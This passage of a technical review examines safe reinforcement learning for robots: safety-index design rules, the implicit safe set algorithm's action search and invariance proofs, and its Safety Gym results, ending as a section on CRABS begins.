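The argument also doesn't need everything that was assumed. If the rule holds, full braking with w = 0 satisfies the inequality in every approaching state, so steering is optional. A car whose tyres cannot deliver full braking and a sharp turn at once would violate the assumption that every combination is reachable, but it could still use the rule against fixed obstacles, because braking in a straight line is enough. The car does need the full value of a_min in every state, including downhill, under load and on a wet road.

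### A worked example

For n = 1 the exponent (n − 1)/n is zero, so the bracket equals 1, and σ and d_min drop out. The rule becomes

k ≥ v_max/|a_min|.

The right side is the time the robot needs to brake from top speed to a stop. The car with a top speed of 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s² needs 4 seconds, which is the coefficient of v in the affine barrier φ = 2 − d + 4v.

For a small robot with a top speed of 1 m/s and braking of 2 m/s², k = 0.5. If we ignore σ, φ ≤ 0 in a head-on approach means d − d_min ≥ 0.5v. At full speed, the robot must keep 0.5 metres between itself and the line d = d_min, although it could stop in v²/(2·2) = 0.25 metres. At 0.2 m/s, it must keep 0.1 metres, although it could stop in 0.01 metres.

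For comparison, the table includes n = 2 with d_min = 0.5 metres, for which the smallest k that satisfies the rule is about 1.21.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Required clearance, n = 1 (m) | Required clearance, n = 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

### Where the caution comes from

The inequality makes k no larger than necessary, because with a smaller k the robot would have no action at the worst state that keeps φ from rising. The excess clearance comes from the form of the index, which is linear in the closing speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With n = 1 and the smallest permitted k, the required clearance is 2v_max/v times the braking distance, or 2 times at top speed and 10 times at a fifth of top speed.

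A robot that follows the boundary d − d_min = kv decelerates at v/k. In the example, it brakes at 2 m/s² at first, but at only 0.4 m/s² once its speed has fallen to 0.2 m/s. It keeps approaching the line d = d_min but never reaches it. If its goal is 5 centimetres outside that line, it can arrive at no more than 0.1 m/s.

The unused braking provides a reserve. If the brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² the engineer assumed, a robot that reaches the boundary at full speed has no action that keeps φ from rising, and the guarantee is lost. But if the safeguard falls back on full braking, the robot stops after 0.5 metres, exactly at d_min. An index built on the exact braking distance for 2 m/s² would have let it pass d_min.

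Zhao and colleagues present the choice of n as a matter of preference. They note that, for a given k, a larger n makes the index stricter at short range and more permissive farther out, and that a larger n usually requires a larger k. As the table shows, the increase in k can cancel the entire gain at longer range. In a head-on approach with σ close to zero, every n above 1 requires more clearance than n = 1 at every speed. Braking power allows a speed proportional to the square root of the clearance. An index with n = 1 allows a speed proportional to the clearance, and a larger n moves the curve further from that square-root relationship.

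The index also rises with closing speed, regardless of where the path leads. Suppose the robot in the example drives at 1 m/s along a straight line that passes 0.6 metres from the centre of an obstacle with d_min = 0.5. It would miss the forbidden circle by 10 centimetres, yet with n = 1 and k = 0.5, φ becomes positive about 0.6 metres before the closest point. The safeguard then makes the robot slow down or turn away unnecessarily.

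In the heat maps, the share of safe actions at the sampled state grew with k, because a larger k gives acceleration more influence on φ. But a larger k also moves the boundary outwards, so the safeguard has to intervene in more states, and reward falls. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state, and the rule supplies this value. In their experiments, they did not choose k by the rule alone. With n = 1 throughout, they used k = 0.375 for obstacles with d_min = 0.05 and k = 0.5 for those with d_min = 0.15, although the rule does not depend on d_min when n = 1.

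### Beyond collision avoidance in the plane

Both versions of the work leave other applications to future research, but some extensions are easy. For example, the same inequality suffices for a drone that brakes equally hard in every direction, because braking against the direction of travel slows the approach to a sphere in three dimensions just as it does to a circle in the plane. In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, Wei and Liu treat safety indices, potential functions and barrier functions as variants of one idea, an energy function that the controller keeps low. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect their design rule to work with other methods of this family.

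The rule is not useful when the command does not set the acceleration directly. Liu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm*, study factory arms that must keep clear of human workers and whose controllers limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk first appears in the third derivative of the distance, so the general recipe requires terms in both ḋ and d̈. The engineer must then choose two coefficients, but the head-on calculation determines only one.

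Other systems have no single a_min. A robot arm's posture determines how hard it can pull its hand back from an obstacle. An inverted pendulum that leans too far will fall no matter what its motor does, so full braking is not available in every state. For these systems, the engineer needs to know how the acceleration limits vary over the state space, which is a good part of the model that ISSA was meant to do without.

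### Later ways of finding an index

*Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023) later turned the design into a general search problem. It starts from the form φ0 + k₁φ̇0 + … + k_mφ0^(m), where φ0^(m) is the m-th time derivative, and searches for non-negative coefficients that make the safeguard's minimisation solvable. The action limits may vary by state, so the method covers the arm, whose limits depend on its posture. It uses only this linear form and leaves nonlinear shaping, such as the power d^n, to future work.

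Checking a candidate index means proving an inequality for infinitely many states, and sampled states cannot prove it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, use algebra instead. They show that a safe action exists everywhere on the boundary if and only if certain polynomial expressions are positive there, and they let a solver search for a proof. The proof writes the expression as a combination of squares, which cannot be negative, and of terms already known to be non-negative. The rule for n = 1 gives a miniature example. Full braking must satisfy k|a_min| − v ≥ 0 for every v up to v_max, and

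k|a_min| − v = (k|a_min| − v_max) + (v_max − v).

The second bracket is never negative, and the first is non-negative exactly when k ≥ v_max/|a_min|. The solver finds such decompositions for systems too complicated to handle by hand, and the method produced working indices for ground vehicles and for robot arms with different numbers of joints. But the method manipulates formulas, so it needs the equations of motion.

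An index computed once can also become outdated, as the car's factor of 4 does on a wet road. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview*, by the laboratory that developed ISSA, gives the example of a robot dog that picks up a heavy load and can no longer turn as quickly. To handle such changes, the laboratory adjusts the coefficients of a sum-of-squares index in real time by gradient ascent, which helps only if the robot detects that its limits have changed.

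Several methods replace the equations with something learned. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a tutorial, lists one that trains the index together with the policy, one that computes safe actions from a neural network model of the dynamics, and one that combines a learned stochastic model with a design rule for limited actions. The last has only a probabilistic guarantee. The index can also be a neural network. According to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory, its neural indices work on problems with more than ten dimensions and restrict the robot less than formulas with a few parameters, but have no guarantee. The laboratory attributes the strong guarantees of the earlier methods mostly to their small number of parameters, but acknowledges that this simplicity can make them overly conservative.

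A neural index without a proof cannot replace the design rule for an agent that must never enter an unsafe state. Recent work on humanoid robots still relies on explicit functions with cautious settings. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) applies a modified safe set algorithm in surroundings where several obstacles can easily become critical at once. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) impose joint limits and collision constraints on a model that describes only the geometry of motion, then tune the barrier parameters conservatively so that the guarantee also holds for the full dynamics under unknown disturbances. On a real robot, the controller enforced several constraints at once during walking, remote operation and balancing on one leg.

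## The implicit safe set algorithm: finding a safe action and proving invariance

With a valid safety index, every state has at least one acceptable action, but the safeguard still has to find one before the robot moves. At every time step, ISSA has to solve the problem

minimise ‖u − u^r‖² over the available actions u, subject to φ(F(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where u^r is the nominal action and F is the black-box dynamics. An action that satisfies the constraint counts as safe here. Checking one takes a single query of F.

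If u^r is unsafe, the closest safe action lies on the boundary of the set of safe actions, because from any interior point one could move slightly closer to u^r and remain safe. The algorithm therefore searches for points on this boundary.

### Searching along random lines

Zhao and colleagues call their search AdamBA, short for adaptive momentum boundary approximation. It has three steps:

1. Draw several random directions in the space of actions, each a vector of length 1.
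2. Starting from u^r, take a step of length β along a direction and query the new action. As long as the result is unsafe, double the step and continue from there, so that the tested actions lie at distances β, 3β, 7β and so on. If a step leaves the range of available actions, give up on that direction.
3. Once a tested action is safe, the boundary must lie between it and the previous one. Halve this interval repeatedly, with one query each time, until it is shorter than a tolerance ε. Keep the safe end.

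ISSA then executes the candidate closest to u^r. Because AdamBA keeps the safe end of the interval, a coarse tolerance moves the action slightly further from u^r but does not make it unsafe.

The small robot from the earlier example has a top speed of 1 m/s, braking of 2 m/s² and k = 0.5. Its action is a pair (a, w) of acceleration and turning rate, each between −2 and 2. The robot is driving straight toward an obstacle at 0.5 m/s and has just reached φ = 0. The policy outputs u^r = (0, 0), which would keep its speed and heading unchanged. With a negligible time step, an action is safe if φ̇ = v + ka ≤ 0, which means a ≤ −1 with any w. ISSA has to find such an action by querying. Suppose it draws three directions and uses β = 0.2 and ε = 0.01.

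| Direction | Distances tested | Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 | Safe at 1.4; seven halvings lead to (−1, 0.75) | 10 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 | All unsafe; the next step leaves the action range | 3 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 | All unsafe; the next step leaves the action range | 3 |

Including the initial check of u^r, this takes 17 queries. The robot brakes at the required 1 m/s² but also turns unnecessarily at 0.75 radians per second, since the closest safe action is (−1, 0). Searching more directions would bring the result closer to that action. The search can also miss safe actions when it doubles its step. Along the direction (−0.6, −0.8), actions are safe at distances from 1.67 to 2.5, but the search jumps from 1.4 to 3.0.

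### The fallback and its cost

If no direction yields a safe action, ISSA queries points on a grid over the action space, refining the grid until it finds a safe action. In the example, a grid with values of ±0.5 and ±1.5 for both a and w has 16 points. The four with a = −1.5 are safe, so ISSA finds one within 13 queries.

This action, the anchor, may be far from u^r, so ISSA runs AdamBA along the line from u^r to the anchor. The initial step is a quarter of the distance between them, so the search tests actions at one quarter, three quarters and seven quarters of that distance. It skips the anchor and may find no safe action. In that case, ISSA searches backwards from the anchor with the same initial step. It first tests the three-quarters point, which the forward search already found unsafe. The boundary therefore lies in the last quarter, and bisection locates it. In the example, the three-quarters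 point is safe, and ISSA has an action with a ≈ −1 nine queries after finding the anchor.

The line search takes little computation, but the grid search can take a great deal. Zhao and colleagues bound the number of grid queries by dividing the width of the set of safe actions in each dimension by the grid spacing, rounding up, and multiplying the results. The spacing must be smaller than the side of some cube that fits inside the set. Since the set's location is not known in advance, the count should use the width of the whole action range. With g grid points per dimension and m dimensions, this gives g^m queries.

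| Action dimensions | 4 points per dimension | 10 points per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 100 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1 million |
| 12 | about 17 million | 1 trillion |

In the worst case, a trillion queries at a million per second take eleven and a half days. ISSA avoids this whenever a random direction hits the set of safe actions, but the guarantee depends on the grid phase because random directions alone may never find that set. The proof shows that the number of queries is finite, but it doesn't show that they fit into one control period, and a real robot, unlike a simulated one, keeps moving while ISSA searches. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grid phase may be too slow for real-time control and suggest running its queries in parallel.

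### From a safe action to an invariant set

For negligible time steps, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2021 that ISSA makes the set of states with both φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 forward invariant. The argument has four steps:

1. A safe action exists in every state. The design rule ensures this for the one obstacle that may be critical. The other obstacles have indices below zero, which no action can push above zero within a negligible time step.
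2. ISSA finds a safe action after a finite number of queries. A sufficiently fine grid contains an anchor, and one of the two searches along the line between u^r and the anchor succeeds.
3. Once φ is at or below zero, it stays there, because the constraint then requires φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ 0.
4. The robot stays in the safe set. To become unsafe, it would have to cross the line d = d_min from outside. On that line, the distance terms in φ cancel, and φ ≤ 0 becomes σ − kḋ ≤ 0. Hence ḋ ≥ σ/k > 0, so the distance is growing and the robot cannot cross inwards.

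The margin σ matters only in the last step. Without it, a robot on the line could have ḋ = 0, and the argument would not rule out a crossing. All four steps depend on each query returning the state the robot will actually reach.

### Where the search can fail

Zhao and colleagues don't fully prove that a fine grid must contain a safe action. They argue that any non-empty set of safe actions contains a small cube, which a fine enough grid cannot miss. But a non-empty set may be a single point or a line, which contains no cube. The journal version requires the set of states the user allows to be regular, meaning that it equals the closure of its interior, which rules out isolated points and lines. This condition on states doesn't prevent the safe actions in one of them from forming a line.

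The design rule permits this case. With the smallest allowed value, k = 0.5, a head-on approach at 1 m/s requires 1 + 0.5a ≤ 0. Only a = −2, full braking, satisfies this, so the safe actions form a line along the edge of the action range. A grid search finds them immediately if the grid includes the edge. Otherwise it fails, however fine the grid is, and a random search succeeds only if a step lands exactly on the edge.

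Making the inequality in the design rule strict solves the problem. If k > v_max/|a_min|, then in a head-on approach every acceleration between a_min and −v/k is safe. This range is at least |a_min| − v_max/k wide. At other angles of approach, the same accelerations are safe as long as the robot doesn't turn towards the obstacle. With k = 0.55, the range is at least 0.18 m/s² wide, and 22 evenly spaced values of a are enough for one to fall inside it. The robot must then keep 0.55 metres of clearance at top speed instead of 0.50.

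This argument concerns acceleration and turning rate, but ISSA searches over motor commands. It still applies if a small change in the commands causes only a small change in the motion. Zhao and colleagues assumed this in 2021 by requiring F to be Lipschitz.

### Why the length of the time step matters

The invariance proof relies on negligible time steps when it assumes that φ cannot jump past zero and that the robot cannot jump across the line d = d_min. Over a finite time step dt, φ changes by φ̇·dt plus terms in dt² and higher powers. The continuous-time condition omits those higher-order terms.

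Suppose the robot approaches head-on at 0.5 m/s with φ = −0.001 and dt = 0.05 seconds. The continuous-time condition allows any action because φ is below zero, so the policy may accelerate at 2 m/s². After one step, the robot is 2.75 centimetres closer and 0.1 m/s faster, and φ has risen to almost 0.08. ISSA would reject this action if its queries covered the full 0.05 seconds, but not if they covered only a tiny fraction of it.

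Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a toy problem. The state of a simulated robot consists of its two coordinates and its heading, and the controls are its speed and turning rate. The nominal policy drives the robot forward at constant speed. The index is φ = (r + R)² − ℓ², where r and R are the radii of the robot and the obstacle, and ℓ is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the line the robot is heading along. If φ < 0, the robot will miss the obstacle as long as it keeps driving straight.

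The system ran for 100 steps of length 0.01. When the safeguard's queries also used a step of 0.01, φ fell steadily until it was below zero. When they used a step of 0.00001 to imitate the continuous-time condition, φ jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. Each of these queries covered only the first thousandth of the movement that followed. The test involves a single obstacle, and a positive φ means the robot is heading for a collision, not that it has collided. Still, the test shows that a safeguard can fail even with an exact model if its queries cover the wrong length of time.

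A finite step also makes the assumption about obstacles stricter, because an obstacle counts as critical as soon as its index could reach zero within one step. For the example robot on a straight course, this happens at about φ = −0.1, so obstacles must be further apart for only one to be critical at a time.

### The discrete-time design rule

For finite time steps, Zhao and colleagues fix n = 1, so that φ = σ + d_min − d − kḋ. They also require

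σ > the largest distance the robot can lose in one step,

(η0/dt + v_max)/k ≤ min{|a_min|, a_max},

and set η = η0|cos α| at every step, where η0 is a positive constant. The division by k is missing from some copies of the preprint, but the proof uses it and Zhao and colleagues print it in the journal version. Without it, the rule would compare a speed with an acceleration.

A head-on approach shows where the second inequality comes from. During one step of full braking, the robot loses a distance of v·dt − ½|a_min|dt², which raises φ by that amount. Its speed falls by |a_min|dt, which lowers φ by k|a_min|dt. For φ to fall by at least η0 overall, we need

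k|a_min|dt − v·dt + ½|a_min|dt² ≥ η0.

The last term on the left can only help satisfy the inequality, so Zhao and colleagues drop it. They then divide by k·dt and substitute the top speed to get the rule. The limit on a_max covers the case where the robot is already moving away and may have to accelerate to make φ fall fast enough.

The factor |cos α| appears in η because the speed of approach and the effect of braking on the distance both shrink in proportion to cos α. If η were constant, a robot moving almost sideways might be unable to achieve the required decrease by braking.

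Turning makes the calculation harder because it adds terms of every order in dt. Zhao and colleagues bound the terms of third and higher order by C·dt²(e^{|w|dt} − 1), where the constant C depends on the robot's limits and on k. This bound is zero when w = 0. They therefore prove that a safe action exists by using one that keeps the angle to the obstacle constant, since the calculation with terms up to dt² is then exact.

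For the example robot with dt = 0.05 seconds and η0 = 0.01 metres, the smallest permitted k is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The margin σ must exceed 0.05 metres, the distance the robot covers in one step at top speed. At 1 m/s, the robot must therefore keep slightly more than 0.65 metres of clearance, compared with 0.50 metres under the continuous-time rule.

The dropped term, ½|a_min|dt², lowers φ a little further, so the robot in the example doesn't need its full braking power. At top speed, braking at 1.92 m/s² is enough, which leaves a range of safe actions 0.08 m/s² wide even though k has its smallest permitted value. In the head-on case, the discrete-time rule therefore gives the set of safe actions the interior that the grid search needs, without a strict inequality.

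The proof that the robot stays in the safe set must now rule out a jump across the line d = d_min. Zhao and colleagues choose a distance σ* that is smaller than σ but larger than the most distance the robot can lose in one step. If the robot is more than σ* outside the line, it cannot reach the line within the step. If it is closer, φ ≤ 0 implies that the distance is growing, and they conclude that it will also be larger at the next step. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because the robot could turn sharply during the step. In practice, they suggest subtracting σ* from the right side of the constraint, which keeps the robot further from the line.

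### Returning from outside the set

With η = 0, ISSA keeps φ from rising but does not force it to fall, so a robot that starts with φ > 0 may stay outside the invariant set forever. With a positive η, φ must fall by η0|cos α| at every step until it reaches zero, but this requirement disappears when the robot moves at right angles to the line between it and the obstacle. The robot could then circle the obstacle at a constant distance, even one below d_min, without violating the constraint.

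To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues add a convergence trigger, which overrides ISSA's choice when φ > 0 and |cos α| is very small. What it does depends on the robot's speed:

- Below half of top speed, it samples actions until it finds a safe one that accelerates (if the robot is moving away) or brakes (if it is approaching) at no less than half of min{|a_min|, a_max}.
- At half of top speed or more, it looks for a safe action with a turning rate of at least half of what the robot can always achieve at such speeds.

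Let Δ_min be the smallest amount by which such a turn changes cos α in one step. The trigger acts when |cos α| is below Δ_min/2 or √3/2, whichever is smaller. The turn then raises |cos α| above this threshold, so the next step must lower φ by at least η0·Δ_min/2.

This requires a safe turn to be available, which Zhao and colleagues ensure by limiting the time step:

a_min/2 + v_max/(4dt) > (a_m + v_max·w_m)(|a_min|/v_max + w_m)dt,

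where a_m and w_m are the largest magnitudes of a and w. The example robot satisfies this if dt is below about 0.098 seconds. The claim in their introduction that the result holds for "any sampling time step" is therefore too broad. The condition also guarantees only that some turn is safe, and this turn may be gentler than the trigger demands. For the example robot, a turn of the required strength is safe.

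From a starting value φ(x_0) > 0, Zhao and colleagues derive that φ reaches zero in fewer than

φ(x_0)/(η0·Δ_min/2) × (v_max/min{|a_min|, a_max} + 1)

time steps. The first factor is the number of decreases needed, and the second is the largest number of steps from one decrease to the next.

The second factor has two errors. Its fraction is the time, in seconds, that a robot needs to reach half of its top speed from rest at half of its available acceleration. Zhao and colleagues treat this time as a number of steps without dividing by dt. For the example robot, the correct number is 10 steps, not 0.5. The derivation also assumes that the trigger always brings a slow robot up to half of its top speed, but the trigger makes the robot brake if it is approaching the obstacle even slightly. A robot that can reverse could brake to a stop and then accelerate away, which at most doubles the time.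 A robot that cannot reverse may stop while φ is still positive, in which case the proof fails.

Even the corrected bound is very loose. At dt = 0.05, the trigger turns the example robot by at least 0.05 radians per step, so Δ_min is about 0.024. Starting from φ = 0.1, the bound allows up to 840 decreases. At 11 steps each, these take almost eight minutes, or about fifteen if the robot has to brake and reverse each time. The uncorrected formula gives about one minute. But if the robot moves straight towards or away from the obstacle, φ reaches zero in at most 10 steps, or half a second.

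If the robot is still inside the forbidden circle when φ reaches zero, it is retreating at more than σ/k, which is about 0.08 m/s in the example. A robot 10 centimetres inside at that point therefore leaves the circle within 1.2 seconds.

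## The implicit safe set algorithm in Safety Gym: violations, reward and computing cost

Zhao and colleagues tested ISSA in Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark that rewards an agent for completing a task and separately penalizes it for entering forbidden areas. In 2021, they reported zero violations during training and 95% ± 9% of the reward that other safe methods earn. The December 2025 journal version repeats both figures.

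### Environments and competitors

Most of the tests use the Point robot, which has one actuator for driving and one for turning and can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². In the goal task, the robot has to reach a target, which then moves to a random new position. The reward at each step is how much closer the robot has moved to the target, plus 1 on arrival. In the push task, the robot has to push a box to the target, and the reward also includes the box's progress toward the target.

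The obstacles are either hazards or pillars. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, and the cost of a step is how deep the robot is inside one. Pillars are solid, and each step in which the robot touches one has a cost of 1. Each of the eight environments contains one or four obstacles of a single size, either 0.05 or 0.15 metres.

The nominal actions come from a policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. Zhao and colleagues compared this combination, PPO-ISSA, with four alternatives:

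- PPO without a safeguard.
- PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost with a weight that grows while the cost exceeds its limit.
- CPO (constrained policy optimization), which restricts each policy update to changes that should respect the limit.
- PPO with the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO ran with a cost limit of zero and otherwise used Safety Gym's hand-tuned default settings. Each algorithm was trained with five random seeds in each environment.

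### Violations and reward

With ISSA, the cost was zero in all eight environments, both in the last episodes and on average over all of training. Since no step can have a negative cost, an average of zero means the robot did not enter a hazard or touch a pillar at any recorded step, even early in training, when the policy had learned almost nothing. None of the alternatives achieved this in any environment.

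Each cell in the table lists the return at the end of training, then the average cost over training, both as multiples of the values for plain PPO.

| Environment | PPO-ISSA | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.05 m | 1.077 / 0 | 1.003 / 0.859 | 1.012 / 0.944 | 1.038 / 1.110 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.05 m | 0.961 / 0 | 0.983 / 0.797 | 1.022 / 0.676 | 1.014 / 0.963 |
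| Goal, 1 hazard, 0.15 m | 1.008 / 0 | 1.086 / 0.760 | 1.011 / 0.398 | 1.018 / 1.048 |
| Goal, 4 hazards, 0.15 m | 0.895 / 0 | 0.948 / 0.645 | 0.932 / 0.303 | 1.038 / 1.063 |
| Goal, 1 pillar, 0.15 m | 1.056 / 0 | 0.968 / 0.239 | 0.976 / 0.494 | 1.017 / 1.063 |
| Goal, 4 pillars, 0.15 m | 0.965 / 0 | 1.035 / 0.159 | 1.060 / 0.221 | 1.094 / 0.780 |
| Push, 1 hazard, 0.15 m | 0.841 / 0 | 1.124 / 0.384 | 0.872 / 0.228 | 1.107 / 0.610 |
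| Push, 4 hazards, 0.15 m | 0.727 / 0 | 0.720 / 0.748 | 0.758 / 0.385 | 0.914 / 1.212 |

When there was only one small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO were hardly safer than plain PPO, and PPO-Lagrangian even incurred 1.6 times PPO's cost in its last episodes. Both methods learn about danger only from the cost signal, which is rare when the robot seldom meets a hazard. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that penalties of this kind cannot produce a zero-violation policy even after convergence, because an agent that no longer ran into danger would receive no penalty and would lose what it had learned about the danger.

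The safety layer did even worse, with a higher cost than plain PPO in five of the eight environments. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear prediction, which fits the simulated physics poorly, and to the lack of a guarantee that a corrective action exists. The choice of signal probably contributed too, since the hazard cost is zero outside a hazard, so the layer can't detect one before the agent enters it.

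The headline figure of 95% ± 9% compares ISSA's return with those of the three safe alternatives, not with plain PPO's. Dividing ISSA's return by each alternative's in each environment gives 24 ratios with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 9%. The ratios range from 75% to 109%. The 9% therefore measures variation across environments and alternatives, not across random seeds. ISSA's return averages 94% of plain PPO's across the eight environments.

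Most of the loss in reward comes from the push task. ISSA kept on average 99% of PPO's return in the six goal environments but only 78% in the two push environments. A robot that pushes a box has less choice of route because it must get behind the box wherever the box is, which may be why ISSA loses more reward there. ISSA also kept less of PPO's return when there were more obstacles, averaging 100% with one obstacle and 89% with four. In the push task with four hazards, however, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO lost about as much reward as ISSA and still violated the constraint.

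ISSA achieved higher returns than plain PPO in three environments. A safeguard only restricts the available actions, so it cannot raise the best achievable return. The higher returns must come from faster learning within the training budget or from chance. Differences of a few percent are weak evidence of a real improvement, since the table covers five seeds and gives no spread.

### The reward cost of k

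In the goal environment with four large hazards, Zhao and colleagues also varied k, the weight of the closing speed in the safety index, and the return fell as k grew. In a head-on approach at 0.5 m/s, an index with n = 1 requires 0.25 metres of clearance if k = 0.5 and 1 metre if k = 2.

The runs with small obstacles used k = 0.375, and the other runs used k = 0.5. If the robot brakes as hard as it accelerates, the first value satisfies the design rule only if the robot never approaches an obstacle faster than 0.94 m/s, and the second only up to 1.25 m/s. The example command for the published code, in Tairan He's *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)*, uses a more cautious k = 1 and a margin of σ = 0.04.

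### Search directions and computing time

The safeguard also reduces reward when its search is coarse. In the same environment, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of random directions that ISSA searches and normalised the results to the run with ten directions.

| Directions | Return | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 0.826 | 0.511 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Beyond ten directions, the return stopped improving, probably because the corrections were already close to the shortest possible. If the boundary of the safe actions is a straight line in the two-dimensional action space, the best of three random directions is on average 45 degrees off the shortest path to that line, which makes the correction about 1.4 times as long as necessary. With ten directions, the average error is 16 degrees and the correction is only about 4% too long.

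Computing time grows in proportion to the number of directions, and about 98% of it goes into running the simulator. Zhao and colleagues leave a faster learned model, with an allowance for its errors, to future work.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the Doggo robot, a four-legged machine with 12 actuators and an 80-dimensional state, in the goal task with one large hazard. ISSA again had zero violations and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned much less reward than plain PPO, which the researchers take as a sign that constrained algorithms struggle to learn complex movement.

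For both robots, they measured how long one call of ISSA takes without parallel computing and how often its search along random directions finds at least one safe action.

| Directions | Point, seconds | Point, success | Doggo, seconds | Doggo, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 | 96.2% | 0.068 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 0.076 | 100% | 0.228 | 92.5% |
| 20 | 0.160 | 100% | 0.461 | 98.1% |
| 100 | 0.737 | 100% | 2.190 | 100% |

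Zhao and colleagues used 10 directions for Point and 20 for Doggo. Doggo has six times as many actuators as Point but needed only twice as many directions, whereas the grid search grows exponentially with the number of actuators. With the same number of directions, Doggo takes longer than Point because its simulation is slower. With 20 directions, about one call in fifty still finds no safe action and has to fall back on the grid.

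A physical Doggo that chose its actions ten times per second would need an answer within 0.1 seconds, and the search takes more than four times as long. Because the directions are independent, several processors can search them at the same time. To test this, Zhao and colleagues built an artificial problem in which half of the range of each action component is safe, so with 12 components only one action in 4,096 is safe. The running time stayed nearly constant as they increased the number of directions exponentially, but only because they searched the directions in parallel. The total amount of computation still grew.

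### How far the theorems cover these runs

Zhao and colleagues attribute the zero violations to their continuous-time theorem, which, like the runs, sets η = 0. However, that theorem assumes a negligible time step, while the simulator uses finite steps. The discrete-time theorem allows finite steps but requires a positive η. Both theorems also assume that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, which an environment with four obstacles doesn't ensure. The zero violations are therefore an experimental result that the discrete-time theorem does not imply.

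The value of η is the smaller problem, because Zhao and colleagues need η to be positive only for a robot that starts outside the invariant set. Their proof that a robot inside the set stays there requires only that η is not negative.

The assumption about obstacles is easier to break. Two hazards of radius 0.15 metres with centres 0.6 metres apart leave a gap of 0.3 metres. Suppose a robot drives towards the middle of the gap at 1 m/s with k = 0.5. When it is 0.45 metres from the line between the centres, it is 0.54 metres from each centre and approaches each at 0.83 m/s. Even without a margin, φ is then 0.15 − 0.54 + 0.5 · 0.83, or about 0.03, for both hazards, so both are critical.

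This need not lead to a violation, because braking in a straight line slows the approach to both hazards. The obstacles in these tests don't move, so the robot can usually avoid a violation by stopping. That may explain why there were no violations with four obstacles, but it gives little reason to expect the same with moving obstacles. The journal version names dense clutter, where several constraints can be active at once, as an open problem.

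The assumption that the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within one control period is harder to judge for Doggo. Zhao and colleagues state that low-level velocity controllers ensure this for both robots, but they give the response time, within 6 milliseconds, in their description of the two-actuator robot. A legged robot's braking depends on which feet are on the ground, so a single limit a_min may not hold throughout a stride.

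In a separate experiment on the return to safety, Zhao and colleagues started plain PPO and ISSA with its convergence trigger from the same unsafe state in 20 trials. With ISSA, the robot reached the safe set within 100 steps, whereas under PPO the cost kept fluctuating. The trigger depends on several of the robot's limits, which they estimated in the simulator. For acceleration, they applied extreme commands and recorded the response. For Δ_min, the smallest change in cos α that a strong turn produces in one step, they took the lowest value in a set of simulated trajectories. The true minimum may be lower, so the time limit in the theorem is only as reliable as this sampling.

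### A perfect copy of the environment

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To check an action, ISSA applies it in MuJoCo, reads the next state and restores the simulator to its previous state. MuJoCo also computes the result when the robot executes the chosen action, so the prediction matches the outcome and ISSA is in effect testing actions on a perfect copy of the environment.

This explains much of the result. Whenever ISSA finds an action that passes the check, φ meets its constraint at the next step because the check has already computed that step. Violations can then occur only if no action passes or if the safety index fails to keep the robot out of the forbidden area. The tests do challenge the index and the search, since both had to work with every policy that PPO produced during training. But the tests include no prediction errors, so they don't measure how well ISSA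 would tolerate them.

The copy also gives the safeguard the simulator's complete and exact current state, while the policy sees only sensor readings, such as acceleration and the distances measured by a simulated lidar. On a physical robot, a digital twin would have to start each query from a measured state. If the measured distance to an obstacle is 3 centimetres too large and the measured closing speed is 0.1 m/s too low, then with k = 0.5 the safeguard underestimates φ by 8 centimetres, twice the margin in the example command. At 1 m/s, the robot also travels almost 8 centimetres during the 0.076 seconds that the search takes for Point.

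The results are good evidence that a policy can learn under a strict safeguard without losing much reward, at least among a few fixed obstacles. They also show that the design rule and the search work together when the dynamics are exact. All the experiments in the journal version are simulated, so they do not show whether a digital twin of a physical robot can be accurate enough or whether the search can finish in time. Zhao and colleagues do not formally analyse the accuracy of the black-box dynamics. In a later paper that adds safety margins for uncertain dynamics, Zhao, He and Liu (2023) list reliance on a white-box or black-box model as a limitation of this family of methods.

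## CRABS: learning the certificate, the dynamics and the policy together

ISSA needs a simulator that returns the true next state and a valid safety index written by an engineer. CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), which Luo and Ma presented at NeurIPS 2021, needs neither. It starts from a single policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. It uses the data this policy collects to learn a model of the dynamics, a barrier certificate and a better policy, and it keeps improving all three as more data arrive. CRABS is therefore model-based, and every safety check relies on the learned model's predictions.

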